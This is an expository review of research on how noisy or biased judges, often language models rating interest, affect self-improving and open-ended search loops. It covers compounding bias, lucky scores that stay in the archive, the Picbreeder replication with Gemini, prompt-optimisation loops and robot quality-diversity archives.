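After the first generation, Generator A produces 12.7% interesting candidates, more than the 10% it started with, so its archive improves. Generator B produces 7.5%, so its archive gets worse. With a perfect judge, every parent would be interesting, as would 30% of A's candidates and 20% of B's. With the noisy judge, those figures are about 16% and 5% in the long run, because most of the parents it selects are dull.

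The judge also compares candidates with entries from the archive, so the archive's contents can change its error rates. If near-duplicates fill the ten entries that the judge sees, it may miss other precedents and pass more dull candidates. If false acceptances rise from 20% to 30%, the first generation's share falls from 31% to 23%. A badly executed idea in the archive can also make a better version look unoriginal. But a duplicate in the archive may make the next copy easier to recognise. A wrongly rejected candidate is not added to the archive, so the same idea can pass later.

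Random error can be less harmful than the table suggests if good candidates reliably produce good ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a language model that learns from graded samples of its own answers. In their analysis, the direction of learning depends only on J, the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If J is positive, good answers eventually take over, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is zero, the answers do not systematically improve, and if J is negative, bad answers take over.

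The judge in the archive example has a J of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. With perfect inheritance, each generation would multiply the odds that a candidate is interesting by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The share of interesting candidates would rise from 10% to 31%, 64%, 88% and then 97% over four generations. The archives in the table stop far short of that because many children of interesting parents are dull. With imperfect inheritance, noise affects the final share as well as how fast it is reached. For pairs as hard as those in *TASTE*, where most judges were near chance, J would be close to zero.

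### When the judge leans the same way every time

Rad and colleagues' result holds only if the grader's error rates are the same for every kind of bad answer. A biased judge breaks that condition. Suppose half of the candidates share a style unrelated to how interesting they are, such as narrow, specific wording. The judge keeps 60% of the candidates with this style and 50% of the others, a gap somewhat larger than the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. Each generation then multiplies the odds that a candidate has the style by 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2.

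| Generation | Odds of the style | Share with the style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 38 | 97.5% |

This calculation assumes that every child inherits its parent's style, all kept candidates have the same number of children, the judge's preference never changes, and there are enough candidates to ignore chance. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If 5% of the children of each style switch to the other in each generation, the share settles at about 77%.

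A judge with only random errors keeps both styles at the same rate, so each style's expected share stays at 50%. Random error therefore mainly makes selection less effective, while consistent bias shifts the archive toward one style. The difference is less clear in a small archive, where a style can disappear by chance. If a loop draws 50 parents at random each generation, the probability that two candidates have different styles falls by about 2% per generation, or by a third over 20 generations. This drift favors neither style, so another run might lose the other one.

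Averaging repeated calls can even strengthen a bias. Suppose interest, the judge's liking for a candidate's style, and random error each contribute a variance of 1 to the four candidates' scores. With one rating each, the winner's interest and style bonus are both, on average, 0.59 above the average of all four candidates. With very many ratings each, both figures rise to 0.73. The judge finds interesting candidates more reliably, but it also selects more strongly for the irrelevant style.

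*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the compounding calculation for models retrained on outputs that people picked from a set. If the set is very large, each round multiplies an output's share by e^r, where r is the chooser's fixed reward for it, and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. The multiplier of 1.2 corresponds to a reward advantage of only 0.18. If the chooser sees just two outputs at a time, the same advantage means the favored style wins 54.5% of the pairs in which only one output has it. Its odds then grow by a factor of about 1.10 per round, so it needs roughly twice as many generations to spread as far.

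Ferbach and colleagues also showed that the average reward rises until only the outputs the chooser rates highest remain, all with the same reward. Even a perfect judge of a fixed quality would reduce variety this way. A judge of novelty should counteract this loss, because a style ought to look less new as it spreads. But it can do so only if it responds to the archive, which RAG-Novelty often failed to do in Liu and Zhai's tests.

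Selection with biased ratings can still maintain or improve true quality. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) proves that average true reward rises or stays the same as long as the exponentials of the true and distorted rewards have non-negative covariance across the current outputs. That condition can hold early in a run and fail later, because once selection has removed the obviously dull candidates, the remaining differences in score may come mostly from style.

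Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found a similar pattern in a model of linear regression. A program estimates some unknown numbers and generates data from its estimate, and a verifier rejects data points that don't fit its beliefs. The program then makes a new estimate from the remaining points. Filtering can improve the estimate at first because it removes noise, but over many rounds the estimate converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

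If the verifier's beliefs are centred two units from the truth, the loop will greatly improve a first estimate that is ten units off but eventually worsen one that is only one unit off. A biased judge of interest may likewise help a poor generator and harm a good one, although interest has no agreed true value from which to measure the distance.

### Lucky candidates that stay in place

Random error can have lasting effects when a program stores a score and never rechecks it, a possibility Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose a candidate with a true quality of 5 received a lucky 7. A challenger with a true quality of 6, whose rating has an error with standard deviation 1, scores above 7 only 16% of the time. If the judge rated both again for the comparison, the challenger would win 76% of the time. The incumbent's lucky error acts as a hidden cutoff because it reduces every challenger's measured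 gain.

Lock-in can grow even when quality does not improve. If 100 equally good candidates have competed for one place, the holder's score exceeds its true quality by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations of the rating error. The next equally good candidate has one chance in 101 of replacing it.

Quality-diversity search divides an archive into cells for different kinds of solution and keeps the best one in each. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, point out that luck can affect both a solution's score and its cell, so an ordinary solution may look new as well as good. One of their remedies empties the archive every generation, rates the solutions again and puts each one back according to its new results. Another stores several solutions in each cell and lets a new solution replace any of them, which keeps lucky scores from being permanent but can also remove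 good solutions.

That danger is the main argument against routine re-rating. In the example above, a challenger with a true quality of 4 beats the lucky incumbent's stored score about once in 700 attempts. If both get new ratings, the challenger wins 24% of the time. Keeping the stored score prevents nearly all changes for the worse, though it also prevents some improvements.

In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) proved that keeping the stored score can be the better side of this trade-off. Their algorithm keeps one string of n zeros and ones, changes it at random, and accepts the new string if its score is at least as high. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. With probability q, the algorithm instead scores a copy in which one random digit is wrong.

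When the algorithm stores scores and changes one digit at a time, it needs at most about n²(1 + q) / (1 − q)² steps on average. At q = 0.2, that limit is 1.9 times as high as without noise. A stored score that is too high lasts only until the search finds a string whose true score matches it. If the algorithm instead rates the current string again at every step, it tolerates far less noise, because a good string has many chances to receive a bad score and be replaced. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, showed that the number of steps then grows faster than any power of n unless the noise rate shrinks roughly in line with (log n) / n².

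The proof requires that the search can find such a string. An interest score may have a maximum, and no challenger can beat an incumbent that got 5 out of 5 by luck. Antipov and Doerr's algorithm avoids this problem because it replaces the incumbent on a tie. The task they study also has one goal and an exact underlying score, so their result doesn't show how often a search for interesting candidates should re-rate its archive.

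The judge's preferences can also become fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose preferences move towards whatever a generative model produces. If the model trains only on outputs these users choose, any type of output can displace all the others, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences. A search loop might create the same feedback by showing its judge previously kept candidates as examples of what is interesting.

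Wei and colleagues prove that adding enough fixed reference data in every round prevents this and leads to the same outcome from any starting point. However, their bound on how strongly the system reacts to small changes appears to require that reference data make up more than five-sixths of the training set. A smaller share might work in practice, but their proof would not guarantee it.

### Why some randomness helps

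Always breeding from the highest-rated candidate can leave a search stuck. Sudholt also studied a landscape with many small peaks on a long upward slope. A simple hill climber stops at a small peak because the nearby points are lower. Noisy ratings blur these dips and let it follow the general slope. Sudholt proved that noise greatly speeds up the search here, although the same kind of noise badly slows it on the strings of ones. In an open-ended loop, a dull-looking task may also be a useful step towards an interesting one.

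A developer can get this benefit without a noisy judge by choosing parents partly at random. One option in ShinkaEvolve, by Lange and colleagues, ranks programs by score and gives the program at rank r a weight of 1 / r^α. Setting α to zero makes every program equally likely to become a parent, and a very large α almost always selects the best. With α = 1 and ten programs, the best becomes the parent 34% of the time and the worst 3.4%.

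*SePO* (2026), which describes a search for better system prompts, chooses parents at random but gives a candidate less weight as its number of children grows. A candidate with nine children has 40% of the weight of one with the same score and no children, so a candidate with a lucky score can't dominate reproduction indefinitely. The weights also depend on the scores, but the lowest-scoring candidate has at least 22% of the highest-scoring one's weight when both have the same number of children. Unlike random rating errors, the randomness in choosing parents can be adjusted by the developer and doesn't put false scores in the archive.

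*SePO* also admits a child that scores slightly below its parent, to allow for noise in the evaluation. This keeps some good candidates that scored low by chance, but it also makes harmful changes more likely to be accepted. In the earlier example of a change that lowers quality by one unit, a margin of half a unit would raise the chance of acceptance from 16% to 31%. Accepting a harmful change does less damage in an archive than in a loop with a single incumbent, because the child joins its parent instead of replacing it.

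## What happened when the loops were run and measured

The most direct evidence about long runs comes from the replication of Picbreeder, a website for breeding images that was online from 2008 to about 2016. A small neural network produced each image by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. Visitors chose an image, picked which of its mutated versions to breed from, and eventually published a result that other people could continue. The site set no overall goal, but visitors bred recognisable faces, insects, skulls and cars.

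Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each session had three steps:

1. The model saw 100 images from the archive and either chose one to continue, which the researchers call branching, or started from random images.
2. It saw 15 offspring, picked one or more as parents of the next 15, and repeated this for 20 rounds.
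3. It published one image to the archive and gave it a title.

After every five new images, a fresh copy of the model also rated a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Earle and colleagues ran each set-up with six random seeds, for 2,000 sessions per run. They instructed the model to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", so its choices reflected how recognisable the images were as well as how interesting.

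### The model's archive and the human one

Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures. Semantic recall measures how closely the best-matching images resemble 1,824 everyday objects. Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread out when a vision model places similar ones close together. Semantic coverage measures the same thing for one-sentence captions of the images. Tree balance measures how evenly descendants are distributed among the published images, so it is low when most of the archive descends from a few of them.

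| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, 100% random actions | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
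| Every choice random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

With the default settings, the model came close to the human archive on recall, but its images were hardly more varied than those from a program that made every choice at random. The archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones.

The low tree balance shows that the model kept branching from the same images. Even when the researchers offered it more varied images, they found that it "always has a clear favorite". The website had also shown its visitors the top-rated and most-branched images, so the display alone doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that thousands of visitors had different tastes, while one model called 2,000 times has roughly the same taste each time. The calculations about consistent bias predict this result, but it isn't a clean test of them because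 nobody measured the model's bias separately from its effect on the archive.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often got stuck on mushroom shapes. The smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two Qwen models collapsed into it completely.

### Random actions, history and personalities

The first intervention replaced some of the model's breeding choices with random actions, usually a random choice of parent. At a rate of 25%, this closed about three-fifths of the gap in semantic coverage between the default archive and the human one, and about a third of the gap in visual coverage. Recall did not fall at that rate, but it did at rates of 50% and above, and Earle and colleagues noticed that the more random settings produced less sharp images.

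It did much less to stop the favouritism. Tree balance peaked at 0.303, still below the human figure, when 75% of the actions were random. The archive looked more varied, but its images still tended to be related to one another.

The second intervention changed how much of the session history the model could see. By default it saw the current step and the one before. With no history, it often published duplicates, and semantic coverage fell to 0.632. Coverage also fell, to 0.661, when the model could see the ten previous steps, and several of those runs produced many almost photographic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a long history reinforces the model's earlier choices about what to make.

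Showing the model the whole session brought semantic coverage back to 0.697, about the default level. But the prompt in that condition also included instructions to explain how the model's image differed from the most similar one in the archive, and not to publish anything redundant or boring. Those instructions, rather than the extra history, may have caused the recovery.

The third intervention gave the model different personalities. Another model wrote 1,000 one-line traits, such as a liking for images that seem weightless, and the program added one at random to the instructions for each session. With only ten personalities, coverage did not clearly improve, because the model returned to the same part of the archive whenever it was given the same personality. Under one personality, which favored the red of terracotta clay, it filled that part with nearly identical swatches. With 1,000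 personalities, the 100 images on display seldom included any made under the current one, so the model usually had to start from other images.

The 1,000 personalities matched the human archive on semantic coverage (0.734 against 0.730). But between 10% and 20% of their images were noisy, mostly grey patterns that were almost absent under other settings. Earle and colleagues think these images may work like adversarial examples, which make a model recognise something that people can't see.

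If so, the match with the human archive may be partly an illusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions used for the semantic coverage score, so it may have described meaningless patterns in many different ways. The researchers suggest captioning each pattern several times to see whether the description stays the same. Visual coverage, which doesn't depend on captions, also rose, from 0.614 to 0.665, but noisy patterns could raise it too.

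### Why a random action is not a rating error

These runs show that some randomness in breeding can help, but not that inaccurate ratings are harmless. The random actions applied only to the breeding steps within a session. Even when every breeding step was random, the model still chose which archive image to branch from and gave the ratings from 1 to 5.

A mistaken rating of 5 can also keep an image among the 20 "top-rated" or 20 "best new" images shown in later sessions. If the model tends to overrate a certain style, many images in that style will get the same advantage. Earle and colleagues did not report how repeatable the ratings were or vary their accuracy, so the effect of rating errors on these archives is unknown.

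### When the judge did as well as an oracle

In OMNI, where the judge marks training tasks as boring, rating errors seem to have done little harm. Zhang and colleagues built an oracle that sorted tasks by the researchers' own definition of interesting. They then compared agents trained with the oracle to agents trained with the language model's judgments, both in Crafter, the simplified Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made of instructions such as "go to a red ball". The two kinds of agent performed almost identically at each of four points during training, and only one of the differences was statistically significant.

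The table gives the median number of tasks that agents learned over ten training runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the model's verdicts | 82 | 14 | 8 |

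Ten runs were enough to detect the benefit of adding the judge, so any remaining gap between the judge and the oracle is probably much smaller than that benefit. But in Crafter, agents trained with the judge's verdicts already learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, which left little room for improvement. The ten runs also shared stored answers from the judge.

The more important limit is that these experiments used a fixed list of tasks. The judge's verdicts changed how often the agent practised each task, but not which tasks existed. A task that the judge wrongly kept could use up training time but could not lead to more tasks like it. The comparison is good evidence that a fairly simple judge can be accurate enough to guide training on a short, clear list. It provides little evidence about how errors build up when kept candidates are used to generate new ones.

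### Swapping the reward in AutoDiscovery

AutoDiscovery bases each new hypothesis about a dataset on earlier ones in the same branch of a search tree, and it extends the branches that have earned the most reward. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) tested four rewards in this search. One was Bayesian surprise, which counts a result as surprising if it changes the model's average belief from "probably true" to "probably false" or the reverse. For the other three, the program asked the model several times whether the hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward.

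People with graduate training in science or technology then rated the hypotheses from each search. The table gives their average ratings.

| Reward that guided the search | Interesting to people | Useful to people | Surprising to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
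| Model asked about usefulness | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

A search guided by the model's ratings of interest found hypotheses that people considered about as interesting as those found with Bayesian surprise. This is weak evidence that the ratings work, because people found the hypotheses from all four rewards nearly equally interesting. Without a search guided by random rewards for comparison, we can't tell whether any of the four made the hypotheses more interesting. People may have found most hypotheses about these datasets interesting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too loosely defined to guide a search.

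The rewards differed much more on surprise, where Bayesian surprise scored 0.67 and the ratings of interest 0.15. Asking the model directly about surprise did worst, at 0.11. The same model gave a useful signal or a nearly useless one depending on how the program measured surprise, possibly because the Bayesian measure uses the result of the experiment, while the direct questions were about the hypothesis.

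Agarwal and colleagues also varied how the program searched. Their preferred method gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited, while a greedy version always follows the branch with the highest reward. In runs of 500 hypotheses, the method with the bonus found 5% to 29% more results that counted as surprising than the alternatives did, and it found the most on 17 of 21 datasets. Its rate of discovery barely fell during the run, while the greedy version's rate dropped. Like the random actions in Picbreeder, these results support a search that doesn't always follow its highest score. But the study used the model's own beliefs to determine what counted as surprising, so the comparison doesn't establish that people would have preferred the results.

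### Loops that score candidates on test questions

Researchers have measured accumulated error most carefully in loops that improve instructions or programs by testing them on questions with known answers. In these loops, the error comes mainly from using too few questions, and a larger set that the loop never sees gives a good estimate of the true quality. This is only an analogy for loops that rate interest, because a model judging interest has no answer key, and calling the model more times would not remove its bias.

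Hu and Tang tested their selection model on loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries or solving school mathematics problems. In each generation, the program compared four rewrites with the current version on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. After the run, Hu and Tang tested the final version on 600 other questions.

The loop's own score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the other 600 questions when it used 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. The instructions often improved. In one set of runs on sorting questions, the average gain was 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and 24.2 with 256. On the mathematics problems, using more selection questions had no clear benefit, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

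The overstatement mattered most when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted some loops with a newer model and an instruction that was already good. The table shows the average of the four planned runs for each setting.

| Task | Selection questions | Gain the loop measured | Gain on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Sorting questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
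| Sorting bank queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Sorting bank queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 questions, these loops' records show steady progress that did not happen. An open-ended loop that reports its judge's average score over time could produce similarly misleading records, and its developer would have no unused questions to check them against.

Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. Hu and Tang tried three rules: requiring a statistically significant gain, choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half, and applying a cutoff calibrated on earlier runs. With 16 questions, requiring significance led to scores 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on question sorting than accepting any measured gain. The other two rules ended about two points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

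Strict rules may fail because they reject real improvements as well as false ones. The first rewrite often produced most of the real gain, so rejecting it can lose most of the improvement. Lock-in may also contribute, because a current version with a lucky score already makes later changes harder to accept. Hu and Tang's results fit the lock-in explanation, since scores overstated the gains from changes accepted later in a run by less than the model for fresh questions predicted, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause.

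A search that tests many candidates roughly can do as well as one that tests a few carefully, even though its scores are much less trustworthy. Hu and Tang also studied GEPA, a program that evolves instructions and returns the one with the best score. With the same budget, it found 91 candidates when it tested each on 16 questions and nine when it tested each on 256. Testing on 16 questions exaggerated the measured gain on sorting questions by 26.5 points, while testing on 256 did not exaggerate it, but the two searches returned about equally good instructions.

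They correct the reported gain rather than change the search. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth as many tests as the search. In an open-ended loop, the nearest equivalent would be to have people rate a sample of early and late candidates without knowing which were which.

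### False progress in an archive

Hu and Tang's main loops kept only one version at a time, while the loop in *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of many. It evolves an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. The archive keeps the best harness for each combination of what was changed and which failure the change was meant to fix. A new harness normally has to show a statistically significant gain over its parent to enter the archive.

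Luo and colleagues removed that requirement in one experiment, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The harness that the program chose in the end was as good as before. But two harnesses entered the archive and became parents even though their gains were indistinguishable from noise, and one of them contained a change that had never run. As a result, the program spent part of its budget on their descendants.

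When it relied on a single test or the average of three, the program also failed to detect that its search had converged. New candidates were by then no better or worse than the existing ones, but the program still recorded progress in 62% to 76% of rounds. Chance can easily produce rates like these, because if a parent and two equally good candidates each get one score with independent errors, one of the candidates will score highest two-thirds of the time. The program stopped after ten rounds with the significance test, but ran to its limit of 20 without it.

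This experiment covered one benchmark, so it can't show how often false entries would damage the final result. The contents of the archive matter more in an open-ended loop, which has no final result to choose. These rounds also show that noise alone can produce a steady supply of newly accepted candidates, which is commonly taken as a sign that such a loop is still finding new things.

Luo and colleagues also ran a rival program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps changes to its own code without a significance test. On a coding benchmark, it selected its best version based on a score of 0.733 from a single attempt at 15 tasks. When they tested that version again, it scored 0.533.

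Quality can also rise and then fall. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), a language model rewrote the rules for a team of players whose only aim was to lower the other team's score in a game about contributing to a shared fund. The program estimated each rule set's quality from only two random seeds. In one run, performance peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and dropped to 0.508 by generation 30. A longer run peaked at 0.917 in generation 23 and ended at 0.516 in generation 60, although a simple hand-written strategy scored a perfect 1. The study attributes the decline to noisy scores and the model's tendency to write ordinary rules, and recommends at least five seeds. If that is right, a loop can lose a good candidate because the scores are too noisy to reliably identify it and the generator keeps returning to familiar ideas.

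### Lucky entries in robot archives

Work on simulated robots has tracked noisy archives over much longer runs. Each cell of these quality-diversity archives represents a different way of moving, and a controller that usually falls over can still enter the archive if it happens to start from a good position. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call an archive with many such entries "illusory" because it looks fuller and better than it is.

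Flageat and Cully measured the effect of lucky scores by running each search and then testing every entry in the final archive 512 more times. They used four tasks: a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". On the walker, the retested scores showed that MAP-Elites, the standard quality-diversity algorithm, had produced a worse archive than a program that tried random controllers. MAP-Elites had kept trying small variations on its existing controllers until one got a lucky score, and then saved that one.

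The obvious remedy is to test each new controller several times before admitting it. With the same number of tests per generation, this screening did no better than MAP-Elites on the six-legged robot and the ant. Flageat and Cully suggest that it rejects early controllers that often fall over but move in a promising way and could have become the parents of better ones.

Re-testing the whole archive every generation avoids this, because the program can admit a new controller after one test and check it later. Each cell in the archive also has reserves, in case an entry turns out to belong elsewhere. On the ant, the hardest task, this method and a variant that also tests newcomers repeatedly beat all the others, but both need many tests per generation. On the other three tasks, the best method was Deep-Grid, in which a newcomer can replace any controller stored in its cell. Re-testing stored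 entries can therefore beat strict screening, but it isn't always best.

An earlier study by Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), tested the final entries 50 more times and measured how much of each archive's total score disappeared. On all four walking tasks, archives built by testing each controller ten times before admission lost less than those built by MAP-Elites. Screening can thus make the stored scores more accurate even when it makes the search less productive, so a developer who needs to know what is in an archive may still prefer to screen.

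In the same study's version of the ant task, every method scored higher with random starting positions than with fixed ones. Flageat and colleagues suggest that this noise helped the search explore. Lucky entries may account for some of the advantage, however, because the comparison used scores recorded during the search.

An archive can also be repaired after the search. Grillotti and colleagues test each entry repeatedly to find where in the archive it belongs, adjust it in small steps until it behaves more consistently, and then use it to fill empty places nearby. This improved the quality and coverage of the archives by at least 50%. The method relies on small numerical changes to a controller, which have no simple equivalent for a written task or research idea, but retesting the entries would work for either.

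These remedies all work because a robot's luck changes from one test to the next. If a language model overrates a candidate every time, re-rating the archive with the same model would not remove that candidate.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have added a measured amount of error to a judge's ratings of interest and then followed the loop for many generations. Zhao and colleagues tested the stability of a judge from an evolutionary loop, but they measured only how much its scores changed. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, adds artificial noise to a model's judgements. Raising the noise from zero to 30% lowered the rank correlation of the resulting scores modestly, from 0.831 to 0.751. But the scores didn't affect what the generator wrote next, so the errors couldn't build up.

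The Picbreeder replication could be used for such an experiment, because its code is public. A researcher could change some of the ratings at random in one set of runs, raise the ratings of one style in another set, and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Cost is one obstacle, as Earle and colleagues put the price of a run that produces about 10,000 images, with the full history of each session, at roughly $10,000.

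The ratings also play a limited role in that program, because they determine only 40 of the 100 images the model sees before branching. A loop like OMNI-EPIC would be a more demanding test, because a single No from the judge removes a candidate for good. Experimenters could reverse a fixed share of the judge's verdicts at random in some runs, and reverse the same number for only one kind of task in others. People would then rate tasks from early and late generations without knowing which runs they came from.
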